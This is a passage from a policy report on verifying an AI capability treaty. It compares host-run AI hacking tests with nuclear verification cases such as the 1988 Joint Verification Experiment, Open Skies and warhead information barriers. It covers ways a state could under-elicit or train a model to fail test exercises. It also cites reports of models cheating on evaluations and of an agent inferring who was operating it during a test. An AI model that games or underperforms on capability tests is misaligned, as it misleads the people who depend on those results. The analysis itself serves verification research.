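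A can also compare the score with the model's performance on other tasks. If B's model leads the world in programming but fails at nearly every intrusion, A has grounds for suspicion, though not strong ones, because gpt-oss had good general skills and still gained almost nothing from training in hacking. A could also repeat some of the exercises on the version that B sells to the public, or judge B's models by their effects on B's economy. Such a comparison would probably miss some uses, including secret cyber operations.

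The car industry shows both the value of this check and its limits. Carmakers run many of their own emissions tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an official test and cut emissions only during it. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. They could do so because anyone can obtain a Volkswagen, but A can't obtain a model that B keeps for its own agencies. We also can't tell from the scandal how often manufacturers game their tests, because the ones who succeed aren't caught.

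States that report on themselves have sometimes avoided inspection by not declaring sites. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments declare their nuclear material and international inspectors check the declarations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a weapon despite the inspections. Stronger rules followed, and Baker found no known major failure under them. This gives rival states some reason to start with an imperfect system for testing AI, provided they can tighten it later.

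If B's model later broke into a network that the test suggested was beyond it, A could demand a re-test. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws on the challenge inspections of earlier arms control, in which one state can ask to inspect a site in another to settle a question about compliance. For a fair re-test, B would have to keep the version it originally tested, perhaps on a drive that both states had sealed. A would also have to know whose model was responsible, which attackers try to conceal, and the re-test would come only after the attack had done its damage.

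Finally, someone on B's team might report the under-elicitation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but they can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose under-elicitation than a secret data centre, which needs builders, suppliers and technicians. A weak test may need only a manager who tells the team to stop early, and the engineers might think the decision was reasonable. Even if an engineer were suspicious, reporting the suspicion to a rival government could look like treason, so the agreement would need a confidential channel and a promise from B not to punish anyone who used it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff, but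 that works only if the staff can't lie convincingly.

None of these checks looks strong enough alone, but they add up. Suppose that observers have a 5% chance of noticing a weak test, comparison with public performance 5%, a re-test after an incident 10% and whistleblowers 10%. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 27%

That is just above the 25% that A needs when G = 1 and L = 3. The figures are invented. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a government careful enough to fool the observers would probably choose its staff carefully too.

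Lowering the limit to allow for an elicitation gap works if the host has made an honest effort. But if the host can depress the score as far as it likes, a limit of 40% is no safer than one of 60%, so a lower limit is useful only alongside a required effort that B can't easily fake. Even then, it risks wrongly accusing the host. The United States allowed for error in much the same way when it measured Soviet nuclear tests, and spent most of the 1980s making accusations that the evidence didn't support.

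### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to an explosive energy, or yield, of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were keeping to the limit, but the treaty remained unratified, and the United States had to estimate Soviet yields using earthquake sensors outside the Soviet Union.

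The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens seismic waves, so a bomb in Kazakhstan registers more strongly abroad than the same bomb in Nevada. A formula based on Nevada can therefore greatly overestimate the size of explosions elsewhere. In 1965 it gave 300 kilotons for an American explosion in Alaska that was really 80.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the US government corrected for this. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Some permitted explosions then appeared to exceed the limit, and between 1981 and 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests were statistically consistent with 150 kilotons or less.

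President Reagan wanted to replace these distant estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Analysts can then calculate the yield from that speed and their knowledge of the surrounding rock. The method requires foreigners to work within metres of a nuclear weapon, and Soviet officials would consider it only if it revealed nothing about the bomb's design.

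Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two governments decided to settle the argument by experiment. In May 1988 they signed an agreement in Moscow to conduct one explosion at each country's test site, with both teams measuring both explosions.

The first test was in Nevada on 17 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the preparations. Forty-five Soviet staff were at the site, under 105 pages of rules. The test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to try out the measurements. Each side used both CORRTEX-style sensors near the bomb and seismic instruments far away.

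Beforehand, each country gave the other the yields, locations and geology of five past explosions, along with rock cores from its test site. An American official said his side had never seen Soviet yields before. Both countries kept the design of their bombs secret. The one embarrassment came when Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in the crates of three Americans leaving the Soviet site. The State Department did not send the three back.

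The Nevada result was awkward for the United States because its favoured method, CORRTEX, gave about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. American officials insisted that the explosion was within the limit, and they may well have been right. If CORRTEX readings can be wrong by a factor of 1.3, as the Reagan administration had predicted for Soviet sites, a reading of 163 could come from a bomb of about 125 kilotons. At such depths, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by around 50 kilotons.

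The second explosion took place near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from seismic data, very close to the on-site measurements. On the day of the explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). But the agreement between the two methods supported seismology, which the administration had dismissed, at least as strongly as it supported CORRTEX.

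### What the experiment did for the treaty

Negotiators used the experience to write a long protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). The protocol allowed the rival state to measure the explosion on site with its own equipment for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

The protocol protected each side from the other's equipment. The visitors could deliver two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for the measurement and inspected the other in private for up to 30 days. Since the visitors couldn't know which set the host would choose, hiding a spying device in either was risky. The host also controlled a switch on the cables that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield, and received a copy of the data.

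The US Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine, however, argue that seismology was already good enough, that the real dispute was over whether to restrict testing at all, and that some American officials liked CORRTEX because arguing about it delayed a complete ban. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the experiment may have done little for the science while still giving a reluctant government a method it was prepared to accept.

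The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had held its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

### Why a model is harder to measure than a bomb

A and B could borrow several practices from the 1988 nuclear tests, including a rehearsal with nothing at stake, joint seals and a copy of the data for each side. A capability score, like a nuclear yield, reveals fairly little about how the model or weapon being tested works.

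But a model's score, unlike a bomb's yield, depends partly on the effort of the people eliciting it, and in a host-run test those people work for B. In Nevada and Kazakhstan, the visitors brought their own instruments. To do the same, A would have to bring its own elicitation methods, and B would want to inspect them. Inspection was acceptable for a cable, which contained little worth copying. If A delivered two sealed sets of exercises and training data, though, B's inspection of the spare set would reveal the methods A wanted to protect.

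A seismic estimate could be too high or too low, so a state that tested a 200-kiloton bomb might see it measured at 250 kilotons instead of 150. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a cheat could not rely on chance to hide the violation. But when B controls the effort, it can push the error in the direction it wants.

The two agreements also differ in what they forbid. The treaty banned explosions above 150 kilotons, so an instrument beside the explosion directly measured what was banned. The grid agreement forbids a model that could shut down a grid, and a test only samples what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly judges that AI as a whole has no equivalent of the nuclear methods for detecting potential harm before it happens.

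Calibration might narrow the gap a little. The two countries exchanged the yields of five old explosions so that each could correct its instruments. A could similarly give B's engineers a password-locked model whose full ability A already knew, and see how much of that ability they recovered. If they recovered 95% of it in a week, A would know that they were skilled, and could ask them to use at least the same methods and computing power on B's own model. Because the engineers would know which model was which, the exercise would measure their skill but not how hard they would try when a high score counts against their own country.

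## Should the test be fixed in advance or adapt as testers learn?

Even if B's engineers try hard, A and B still have to decide whether the engineers should follow a plan that both states signed months earlier or change their approach as they learn what the model can do.

A frozen protocol is a test plan that both states agree on before anyone sees the model. It lists the tasks, the tools, the training recipe, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and nobody may change them during the test. In the grid case, it might require B to fine-tune the model on 500 named examples and then allow ten attempts at each of 1,000 intrusion exercises, with at most 10 million tokens per attempt. An adaptive protocol fixes the goal and usually the budget, but lets testers see each result before choosing what to try next. If the model keeps forgetting which machines it has broken into, the testers can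 give it a better way to keep notes and run the exercises again.

Fixing a test properly in advance takes more detail than researchers usually write down. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor checked in full, only 21% stated whether the testers had switched reasoning on. If A and B forgot to specify such a setting, B could choose the weaker option without breaking any rule.

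### Why rivals might prefer a fixed test

If the test plan is fixed in advance, each government's security services can read it line by line and strike out whatever they don't want the other side to see. There should then be few surprises during the test.

A fixed test also makes scores comparable between A's model and B's, and from one year to the next. When AISI described an international exercise in testing AI agents in 2025, it said earlier rounds had shown how much small changes in method can shift results.

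A fixed plan also makes disputes easier to settle. A and B could argue for months about whether B's engineers tried hard enough, but they can check a log to see whether the engineers made the ten attempts the plan required. B's engineers also can no longer stop early, which was the easiest way to cheat in a host-run test.

### How Open Skies fixed its cameras

The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of cooperation between rivals, shows how much work it takes to freeze a measurement. Members signed the treaty, which let them photograph one another's territory from unarmed planes, in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. The text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) limits how much detail each sensor may pick up:

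| Sensor | Finest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm |
| Radar | 3 metres |

Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members, so nobody gave away a secret camera by using one.

A camera picks up finer detail the lower it flies, so the members turned the 30 cm limit into a minimum height for each camera. UNIDIR's *Open Skies*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains how inspectors worked it out. They laid out a target with 19 pairs of black bars, which ranged in width from 50 cm down to 6.25 cm, and the plane flew over it at least five times. Ten inspectors from different countries then examined the film, and each picked the narrowest pair they could still tell apart. They dropped the highest and lowest readings and averaged the other eight. Leaving aside a correction for contrast, each pass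 gives

minimum height = height flown × (30 cm ÷ width of the narrowest bars resolved)

and the inspectors took the average over all the passes. A camera that resolved 25 cm bars from 1,000 metres could therefore fly no lower than 1,200 metres. In practice, members tolerated anything from 25 to 35 cm. A member that later doubted whether a plane still carried the certified sensors could ask for a demonstration flight.

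The Soviet military still feared that visitors would hide forbidden sensors on their planes. It accepted the flights only because the host won the right to supply the plane, and in return Moscow opened its whole territory. The United States and others then insisted that a host's plane carry every permitted sensor, working at the full resolution allowed. A and B would strike a similar bargain if B ran the test itself but had to meet a minimum level of effort.

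The members fixed the choice of cameras in advance but let the visiting state choose its route. It could plan to fly over any point in the host country and had to show the host its plan only 24 hours before take-off. A and B could copy this by fixing the tools and the training recipe in advance and letting A choose the exercises at short notice.

Negotiators signed the treaty before they had finished working out how to verify even a simple figure like 30 cm. The rule they adopted three months later measured the width of one bar, while the usual standard counts a bar and a gap together, so the treaty's 30 cm meant about 60 cm in ordinary terms. According to UNIDIR, this disappointed many participants. In a 2001 trial, a German target and a French one gave minimum heights 20% apart because their bars were spaced differently. Replicas of a grid operator's network are far more complicated than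 painted bars, so results from two of them could easily differ by more than that.

The standard also became outdated. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty's cameras show less detail than the 25 cm satellite images now on sale. Members could agree to better sensors, but any one of them could block a change. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that in September 2018 the United States was the only one of 23 states to refuse to certify a Russian plane with a digital camera. Members had already approved that camera for two other Russian planes. The United States reversed its decision eight days later.

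Careful certification could not protect the Open Skies Treaty from politics. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. But the members had flown more than 1,500 missions since 2002, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The lasting disputes SIPRI lists were about flight safety, territory and national security, so fixing the instruments in advance seems to have prevented lasting disputes about them.

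### How a fixed test goes wrong

A host that knows a camera's resolution can hide its tanks, but it can't change how the camera works. B has more options if it holds the full protocol, because it can run the whole test at home and keep adjusting its model until the score is 59%, just under the limit. A would see the same score whether B had honestly removed the model's ability to hack or had trained it to fail these 1,000 exercises and little else.

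Test writers can also fail to think of an ability. If every exercise starts after the model has broken into a laptop, the test will not show whether the model could persuade a control-room operator to reveal a password.

Testers often discover faults only once a test is running. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and problems with the tools, either of which can make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating can make a model look stronger, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers bound by a frozen protocol would have to keep using a broken tool or counting successes they knew to be false.

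Attackers who revise their methods after each failure have repeatedly got past safeguards that held up in fixed tests.

### Scores that moved when testers changed the test

The best measurements of this effect concern how much computation a model may use during a test. Until late 2025, many models' performance on hacking tasks levelled off early, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. If A and B had fixed a protocol that October with an ordinary token limit, it would have seemed sensible at the time but been out of date within weeks.

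AISI's researchers also gave the models a tool that condenses earlier work so that a long attempt fits in a model's working memory. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the researchers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The researchers warn that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

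AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking task that leading models can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. That length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra computation. A fixed limit would therefore understate each new generation's capability by more than the last's.

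Other subjects give a more mixed picture. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the token limits on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
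| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks may have had little room to improve because testers already give them large budgets.

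McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer, which raised scores on all five benchmarks by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. That feedback is generous for an exam but realistic for an attack on a grid, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

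None of these researchers quite ran an adaptive test, since they chose their settings beforehand and deliberately kept their methods simple. Testers who responded to each model's particular failures might gain more, or they might gain very little, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it tried one method after another to elicit hacking ability from gpt-oss.

### What each change reveals

Adapting the test has a bigger drawback between rivals than inside a company, because it reveals more of the tester's research. If B sees only A's finished recipe, it learns one method and one score. If B watches A try 20 versions, it also learns which changes helped, how much each one helped and which weren't worth trying, all of which it would otherwise have to research itself. When A responds to a failure by changing how the model keeps notes, B can also see what A thought was wrong and how A would probably fix the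 same fault in its own models.

Meanwhile, A learns about B's model. Scores alone reveal little. A score out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits of information, so 20 rounds carry at most about 200 bits, or roughly 25 characters of text. But testers who see only scores have to guess why the model failed. To adapt well, they need to read the model's attempts, which would also give A material for distillation.

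The model under test can pick up information as well. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent that its engineers had run in a closed-off test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a test ran on B's machines, B would keep whatever the agent wrote down.

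### Adapting within agreed limits

Some changes need no judgement, so A and B could freeze the rule for making them. They might agree to keep doubling the token limit until it stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising when the tokens run out:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score at a given token limit, and g is the number of points a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Suppose B's model solves 52% of the exercises with 25 million tokens per attempt and 55% with 50 million. Then g is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10, so the testers have to continue. If the trend held, the model would reach the 60% limit at about 160 million tokens. Neither state gives away a method, because both already know that more tokens can help. The cost is also bearable, since an average run at 50 million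 tokens cost AISI about $10. At that rate, one attempt at each of 1,000 exercises would cost about $10,000.

A rule like this can't produce a better tool. To make room for one, A and B could add a short adaptive period after a minimum frozen test. Out of 20 working days, they might spend 12 on the frozen test and 8 on adapting, during which A could make up to five changes and see records of up to 50 failed attempts. They would compare models by their frozen scores, but a model would fail if either of its scores went above 60%. The caps on changes and records would protect B more than the cap on days, since a skilled tester can learn a lot in an afternoon.

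The adaptive period would also help A decide how much to trust a pass. If five changes raised the score only from 48% to 49%, A would have some reason to think that further changes would add little. If they raised it to 57%, the model would still pass, but A would be right to worry that a sixth change could make it fail.

Alternatively, each state could adapt its test at home. State A would try hundreds of variations on its own models and bring only the finished test, so B would never see the failures or learn how much each improvement helped. B would still get the finished exercises and tools, and could learn from whatever they reveal.

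But a method that A has tuned on its own models may not suit B's. McFadyen and colleagues found that models differ in how many tokens they can use before they stop improving, and on FrontierMath the two oldest levelled off first. If A set the token limit by practising on an old model, it would stop a newer one while it was still improving. Where B's developers have published the weights of an earlier model, A could practise on that.

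### Secret tasks with a public commitment

If A prepares its exercises in private, B may suspect that A will rewrite them, or change the scoring, after seeing how the model does. If A shows them early, B can prepare for them. A cryptographic hash, the same kind of code as the fingerprint of B's model file, offers a way out. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file that gives the same code. The test would go like this:

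1. A writes 1,000 exercises with their scoring rules, and adds a different long random number to each.
2. A calculates a hash of each exercise together with its scoring rules and random number, and publishes the list of 1,000 hashes.
3. B gives A the fingerprint of the model that it will submit.
4. B picks 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000. A hands over the exercises with those numbers, and the model attempts them.
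5. A reveals the scoring rules and random numbers for those 100. B recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published list.

Without the random numbers, B could hash thousands of likely exercises in advance and look for matches. Because B picks exercises without seeing them, A can't save the hardest ones for this model. The other 900 stay secret for later tests.

If the hashes match, B has proof that A settled the exercises and the scoring before the model attempted anything. A can also check the model file against its fingerprint, and a match proves that B did not alter the model after receiving the exercises.

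But matching hashes don't prove that the exercises were any good. A could commit to 1,000 puzzles that have nothing to do with electricity grids, so the two states would still have to agree beforehand on the kind of exercise and how hard it should be. Even if the hashes match, B's spies could have stolen the exercises months earlier, B's engineers might not have tried hard, and B might use a different model from the one it submitted.

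The scheme also keeps an exercise secret only until the test begins, because B can copy any exercise that runs on its machines. A can therefore use each exercise only once, and its 1,000 exercises will last for ten tests. If an exercise is built around a secret software flaw, even one use could reveal the flaw to B, so A should run it only on hardware that B can't read.

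## What do nuclear warhead inspections teach about testing without seeing?

Rival states have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Since the 1980s, weapons laboratories have been designing machines that measure a warhead and hide the measurement from everyone, including the inspectors.

According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), treaties between the United States and Russia have largely limited missiles and bombers. Inspectors can count those without learning how a warhead works. A treaty on the warheads themselves would be harder to check. Suppose a host country promised to dismantle 500 warheads and presented 500 sealed containers. The host could secretly keep one warhead for every dummy the inspectors accepted.

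Opening the containers would settle the question but give away the design. An ordinary radiation measurement would also reveal too much. Plutonium emits gamma rays whose energies show its exact mix of isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights), and a count of its neutrons helps show how much there is. Yan and Glaser write in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York proposed in 1988 taking such readings but keeping them confidential. Arms controllers call this kind of system an information barrier.

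### From detector to green light

One of the best-documented barriers is the AVNG, which Russian engineers built after experts from Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had worked out its requirements. It tests a sealed container for three things: whether it holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material, and whether there is more than 2 kg. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. Slightly simplified, a measurement goes like this:

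1. The operators put the container in a shielded chamber, where one detector counts neutrons and another records the energies of gamma rays.
2. Shielded cables carry the signals to computers in a shielded cabinet. The computers have no hard drives. Their program sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the readings sit in memory that empties when the power goes off.
3. The computers calculate the results. If the neutrons imply 66 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6.6% of the plutonium, the total is 66 ÷ 0.066 = 1,000 grams.
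4. A separate unit compares each result with its threshold. Here, 1,000 grams is less than 2 kg.
5. A one-way link passes only the three answers to a panel outside, which shows a green or red light for each.

A separate circuit called the security watchdog controls the power. If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts all power and the readings are lost.

### Who checks the machine?

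The host must check that the machine doesn't leak secrets, which arms controllers call certification. The inspector must check that nobody has rigged the machine to accept scrap as a warhead, which they call authentication. The two conflict because detailed readings would help the inspector trust the machine but could also reveal the warhead's design. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification a prime opportunity for the host to tamper with the machine. Under the New START treaty, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days before an inspection.

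This conflict made faults hard to diagnose in two early American prototypes. The faults were intermittent and appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could see nothing but the final lights. Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes, and suggest letting only the host read error codes, through another one-way link that prevents the host from interfering with the machine.

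Random selection helps guard against tampering. Suppose the two sides build ten identical machines and the host checks them all for leaks, in private if it likes. The inspector then picks one at random to use and three others to take home and dismantle, and both sides seal the rest. The host is unlikely to let the inspector take away a machine that has measured a warhead, but the inspector can learn about that machine by dismantling the three unused ones.

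If the host has rigged two of the ten machines, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the inspector uses a rigged one, and then a 2 in 3 chance that the other isn't among the three the inspector dismantles. The host therefore gets away with it about 13% of the time. Rigging any other number gives the host worse odds. This assumes, optimistically, that the inspector's engineers would recognise a rigged machine when they took it apart.

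Simple hardware makes that more likely. Operators can give the AVNG instructions only through a few switches, and its custom electronics consist of standard modules that each do one job. A later American system used commercial parts, some of them bought "blind", from suppliers who didn't know what the parts were for.

The AVNG's designers also worried that it might work correctly on a test sample but give a false result on a warhead, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. They therefore gave it an open mode, in which inspectors measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data, and a secure mode, in which they see only the lights. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the measuring computer receives no information about which mode is on, so it has to treat every container alike.

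Joint design gave the Americans further confidence in a machine that Russians had built. Experts from the two countries met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010), a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concludes that adversaries can design such a machine together, but that doing so takes a great deal of work. Luke also thinks the two sides succeeded partly because they had agreed on exactly three things to measure, and considers it a waste of resources to research "advanced" barriers without a particular measurement in mind.

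### What the programmes achieved

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the initiative aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from Russian and American weapons while it was still in a classified form. American engineers showed the first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999.

On 16 August 2000, in a separate American project, a team measured a real weapon pit (the plutonium core of a warhead) in front of Russian officials. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the system confirmed six properties, including the plutonium's age and symmetry, without releasing classified information. The Russians also watched the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

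The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. After elections in both countries, the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away", in Shea's words. The initiative produced a draft verification agreement that Shea and Rockwood think states could still use. The laboratories finished the AVNG and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a closed Russian nuclear city.

The American observers at Sarov weren't allowed near the machine. They sat in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera.

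*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the machine showed the correct lights every time. The machine also shut down properly when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power. But the paper lists no measurement of the hardest case, one of four plutonium samples the Russians had prepared. That sample was exactly on two thresholds, with a mass of 2 kg and an isotope ratio of 0.10.

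Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007, the first collaboration on this kind of research between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their battery-powered machine checks only whether plutonium is weapons-grade. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two countries tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed it to improve its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014. They wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to the chip's own instructions, to see which was easier to check. They still call the machine a research tool and warn that using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

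In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. Their hosts refused, for security reasons, to discuss how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts might fool the detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that inspectors' confidence was also easy to disrupt in an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

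| Programme | What the machine checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 (AVNG finished later) | Presence, isotope ratio and mass of plutonium | Worked at Sarov in 2009 on unclassified samples |
| American demonstration, 2000 | The same, plus age, symmetry and absence of oxide | Confirmed the declared properties of a real weapon pit |
| UK–Norway Initiative, from 2007 | Presence and isotope ratio of plutonium | Research tool |
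| China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, 2011 | Six properties of plutonium parts | Built; works much like the American system of 2000 |

No treaty seems to have used an information barrier to identify a warhead. Much of the research in the 1990s was meant for the Mayak store in Russia, where inspectors would have checked that plutonium came from weapons. Yan and Glaser report that Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium it had already converted to an unclassified form. This avoided the secrecy problem, but inspectors could no longer tell whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

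Baker found that on-site inspections under the US–Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurement, so their good record is little evidence that information barriers work. A and B would rely on these barriers, which have worked in demonstrations but never under a treaty.

### Agreed values or a reference item

The AVNG performs an attribute test, which checks whether an object has properties that both sides expect of a real warhead. The limits set for these properties have to be loose, both to let every warhead design through and because a precise limit could itself reveal a secret. Loose limits might also accept objects that aren't warheads, as Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) warn in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*.

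Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host can also tell from the thresholds exactly which diversions will go unnoticed. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold were 2 kg, the host could remove 1.9 kg and still get a green light.

A template test doesn't need agreed values. The machine measures a reference warhead, stores the readings and checks whether later items match them. The comparison can be very precise because the readings stay behind the barrier. It can also include features too revealing for an attribute test, such as the size of the parts.

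Template tests have worked well on real components. The Pantex plant in Texas has used one since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits. TRIS, a later system based on it, uses only 16 numbers per item (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). In a blind trial, another American system correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components.

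If the reference item is a dummy, every dummy that matches it will pass. Arms controllers call this the "golden warhead" problem. One remedy is to choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm them all with dummies. The two sides then have to store the secret readings where neither can change them, perhaps under a lock that needs a key from each.

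### Comparing without measuring

Information barriers also have a more basic weakness, which is that the secret readings exist inside the machine, so a hidden channel could leak them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a template test that never records these readings. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

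In the test, a beam of fast neutrons passes through the object and strikes a bank of detectors behind it. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

Suppose that 1,500 neutrons reach one detector when the reference warhead is in the beam. The host has loaded that detector with 3,500 counts, so that the total comes to 5,000:

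| Object in the beam | Loaded beforehand | Neutrons arriving | Total the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine warhead | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Warhead with plutonium removed | 3,500 | 1,900 | 5,400 |

The host loads all the other detectors so that a genuine warhead brings them to 5,000 too, producing a blank picture. Chance typically moves a count of 5,000 by about √5,000, or 71, so an excess of 400 is a clear sign of cheating.

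The host could try to hide the missing plutonium by loading only 3,100 counts into the detector meant for the altered warhead. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. If the inspector swaps them, the altered warhead shows 5,400 and the reference shows 4,600. A cheating host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping each round, so after n rounds the chance of catching it is

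1 − (1/2)ⁿ

The chance of catching a cheating host is 50% after one round and about 97% after five. The detectors can be containers of liquid in which neutrons leave bubbles, so there are no electronics for either side to rig.

The evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory work. In a 2012 simulation by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, an earlier version of the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then showed experimentally that bubble detectors can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. Researchers at MIT proposed an alternative method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). It checks both shape and isotopes, and also protects the information without electronics or software.

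The method protects the host only if the objects match. Even an honest host could reveal part of a warhead's outline by setting it slightly askew, because the difference would appear in the counts. The method also doesn't solve the golden warhead problem, since it can show only that two objects are alike.

### The same parts in an AI test

Most parts of a warhead inspection have a counterpart in the grid test:

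| Warhead inspection | Test of B's model | How well the comparison works |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead's design | The weights | Well, though whoever copies the weights has the weapon itself |
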